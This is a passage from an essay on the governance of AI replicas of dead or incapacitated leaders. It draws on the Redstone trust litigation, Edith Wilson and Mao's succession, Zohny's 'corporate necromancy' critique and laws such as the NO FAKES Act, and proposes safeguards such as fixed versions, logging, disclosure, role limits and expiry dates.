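- **January 2019:** Cowan ruled that Redstone had had the capacity to change his trust in October 2015 and May 2016, and that nobody had unduly influenced him, according to TheWrap's *Sumner Redstone Had Mental Capacity to Change His Estate, Judge Rules*. By then Herzer had agreed to repay $3.25 million and not to challenge his estate plan, according to Palmeri, in *Sumner Redstone Settles Legal Battle With Ex-Confidante*.

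A month before that last ruling, Cowan had found Redstone incapacitated because of his speech disorder and had appointed a guardian for the case. Cowan did not find him mentally incompetent.

Shari Redstone's side won, and the changes to the trust stood. Viacom and CBS merged in 2019, as she had wanted. But Cowan's last ruling concerned her father's capacity to sign particular documents, not who ran National Amusements from day to day. Her father kept formal authority, while much of the real authority probably passed to her. In his May 2018 ruling, Bouchard wrote that she "effectively controls" the family's votes at CBS, though he took his account largely from CBS's complaint.

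Judge Cowan could watch Redstone curse Herzer and hear him say his daughter's name. But a judge deciding whether a dead founder's replica was faithful would have only the founder's records, the replica and the testimony of other people, including those who ran the replica.

### Regents and interpreters

Someone who chooses which questions to put to a leader's replica has the same kind of power Edith Wilson had during her husband's illness. After US President Woodrow Wilson had a severe stroke in October 1919, she controlled which papers and visitors reached him. She wrote in her memoir that she made no decisions about public affairs and chose only what was important enough to bring to him, but he couldn't decide a matter if she left it out.

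China's leaders fought over the words of Mao Zedong after he died in 1976. His successor, Hua Guofeng, relied on a note in which Mao had told him, "With you in charge, I'm at ease." In February 1977 the main party newspapers published a promise to uphold whatever decisions Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This was awkward for Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had removed from power twice.

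Deng and his allies answered with a slogan Mao had used, "seek truth from facts", and argued that experience should test even Mao's policies. By the end of 1978 Deng had prevailed. In 1981 the party declared that Mao had made grave mistakes, but that Mao Zedong Thought was the party's collective wisdom and would remain its guide. Deng could then keep Mao's authority while pursuing market reforms that Mao would probably have opposed.

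Hua and Deng could both quote Mao. A replica trained on all his writings would have contained material to support each of them, and its operator could have favoured either by changing how much weight it gave to Mao's last years.

### Corporate control of the dead

In *The Specter of Corporate Necromancy* (2025), the philosopher Hazem Zohny uses the term "corporate necromancy" for the commercial control and exploitation of digital copies of dead people. The paper responds to Iglesias and colleagues, who had argued that such a copy could preserve some of a person's relationships, influence and projects. They imagined someone facing an imminent nuclear strike who can use a machine to create a digital copy of themselves before dying, and they assumed that the machine would keep private data secure. They suggested that the copy might be better than leaving nothing behind, even if it isn't conscious.

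Zohny thinks this assumption makes the choice look too attractive. The company hosting the copy would probably have to update it as technology changed, and the company's owners could change too. The company could make the copy promote products or political causes the person would have opposed. Advertisers used film of the dancer Fred Astaire to sell vacuum cleaners after his death. Misuse might begin decades after the person's death and would have no natural end, so Zohny argues that a copy could be worse than no copy.

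He adds that encryption and offline storage wouldn't fully solve the problem, because anyone who can talk to a copy can record its answers and train another copy on them. This is a serious objection for a family that wants to protect a relative's memory, but it matters less to a trust or company, which can decide to accept answers only from one particular copy.

Zohny is right that hosting a copy gives a company power over it. His claim that the harm could be unlimited is weaker, since someone would have to keep paying to run the copy and people would have to keep caring what it said. That claim also depends on the disputed view that events after death can harm a person. For an institution, the danger is probably greatest in the first few years after a leader's death, when staff still trust the leader and the leader's successors are competing for control.

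### Who may lawfully make or keep a replica?

A company usually owns the copyright in what its employees write as part of their jobs. It may therefore be able to train a replica on a former chief executive's memos without the heirs' copyright permission, although contracts and privacy law can restrict this. The heirs normally inherit the copyright in the executive's private letters and diaries, so a company and a family that disagree could each build a replica from different papers.

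Rights over a person's face and voice are separate. In the United States, they depend mainly on state law. In New York, for example, control over the commercial use of a celebrity's name, image and likeness continues for 40 years after death, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Academics propose anti-"ghostbot" clauses for wills* (2023).

A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give everyone a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously sent it to the full Senate on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026). During their lives, people could license the right but not sell it, and the right would expire no later than 70 years after death, according to IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026).

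The House version of the NO FAKES Act would generally limit licences from living people to ten years. After death, the right would last ten years, and heirs could renew it for five years at a time if they showed recent authorised public use, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). This would give heirs a reason to keep a founder's replica in public view even if the founder would not have wanted this.

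The bill would do little about the replicas most likely to affect an institution's decisions. It covers voices and visual likenesses, so it appears to exclude a replica that advises staff only in text. It comes much closer to covering Klarna's avatar, which read out results the company had already finalized.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious, and to disclose deepfakes. It doesn't require them to tell employees which person wrote a replica's instructions. The EU's data protection law gives living people some control over the use of their personal data, but it doesn't cover the dead, so member states can set their own rules for dead people's data. In Germany, heirs can enforce commercial rights in a person's likeness for ten years after the person's death.

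China's Civil Code protects a person's likeness against digital forgery and extends similar protection to the voice. A dead person's spouse, children and parents can sue over misuse of the person's name, likeness, reputation or privacy. Separate rules require providers of face- and voice-editing tools to tell users to get consent from the person they imitate. As in the American bill, much of this protection concerns how a replica looks and sounds.

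Privacy and data protection rights under British law don't pass to a person's heirs. In *Governing ghostbots*, Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023) propose letting people put an enforceable "do not bot me" clause in their wills. McVey also suggests a worldwide searchable database of such requests. A clause in a will might do little to stop an employer that already holds years of a leader's messages, so a chief executive who doesn't want a replica should also put the ban in her employment contract. One who does want a replica could use the contract to specify who may operate it and for what purpose.

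### Remedies

A safeguard that stops an operator from tampering with a leader's replica can also make it harder for the institution to depart from that leader's wishes. A founder and the institution she leaves behind may therefore want different protections.

**Fixed versions** protect the founder's wishes. While the founder is alive, a technician can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the documents and the instructions. If anyone later changes even one character, the fingerprint will no longer match. This check works fully only if someone holds a copy of the weights, because a supplier can replace its own private model. A fixed version also preserves any bias it had when the founder approved it.

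**Independent custody** also mainly protects the original. A trust company could hold the approved copy and question it, so the heirs and managers couldn't edit it. The trust company would then be the operator, so the founder would need to decide who could dismiss the company. Redstone's trust had seven trustees, but a single fax started the process of replacing two of them.

Logging questions and answers protects both the leader and the institution. An auditor could see whether someone asked the same question 72 times, and could repeat a question with different wording or with some of the documents removed. Nobody could check Edith Wilson's accounts of her husband's wishes this way. The log has to include discarded answers, and the operator must not have a private copy of the replica to practice on without being recorded. Access to the log should be limited, because staff may ask fewer honest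 questions if they know that the leader or a court might read them.

Disclosure helps the people who receive the replica's answers, but an "AI-generated" label tells them very little about who has influenced the advice. They also need to know who operates the replica, the date of its latest documents, and what has changed since the leader last approved it. A board should see this information beside each recommendation, because few directors will look for it elsewhere.

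Limiting a replica's role protects the institution from both the leader it copies and whoever operates it. A company could let a founder's replica comment on product design but bar it from advising on dismissals, the sale of the company or the replica operator's pay. The company should also bar the replica from advising on its own renewal. These limits work only if directors remain free to reject the advice the replica is allowed to give.

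**Expiry dates** protect the institution most directly. An expiry date ends the replica's special role without anyone having to prove that it has done harm, much as a sunset clause ends a founder's extra votes. It also ends the operator's chance to use the founder's name. A company might let the role last for three years after the founder's death and renew it only by a vote of directors who have no part in running the replica. If they vote against renewal, the company can keep the founder's documents as an archive and switch off the part of the replica that gives new advice.
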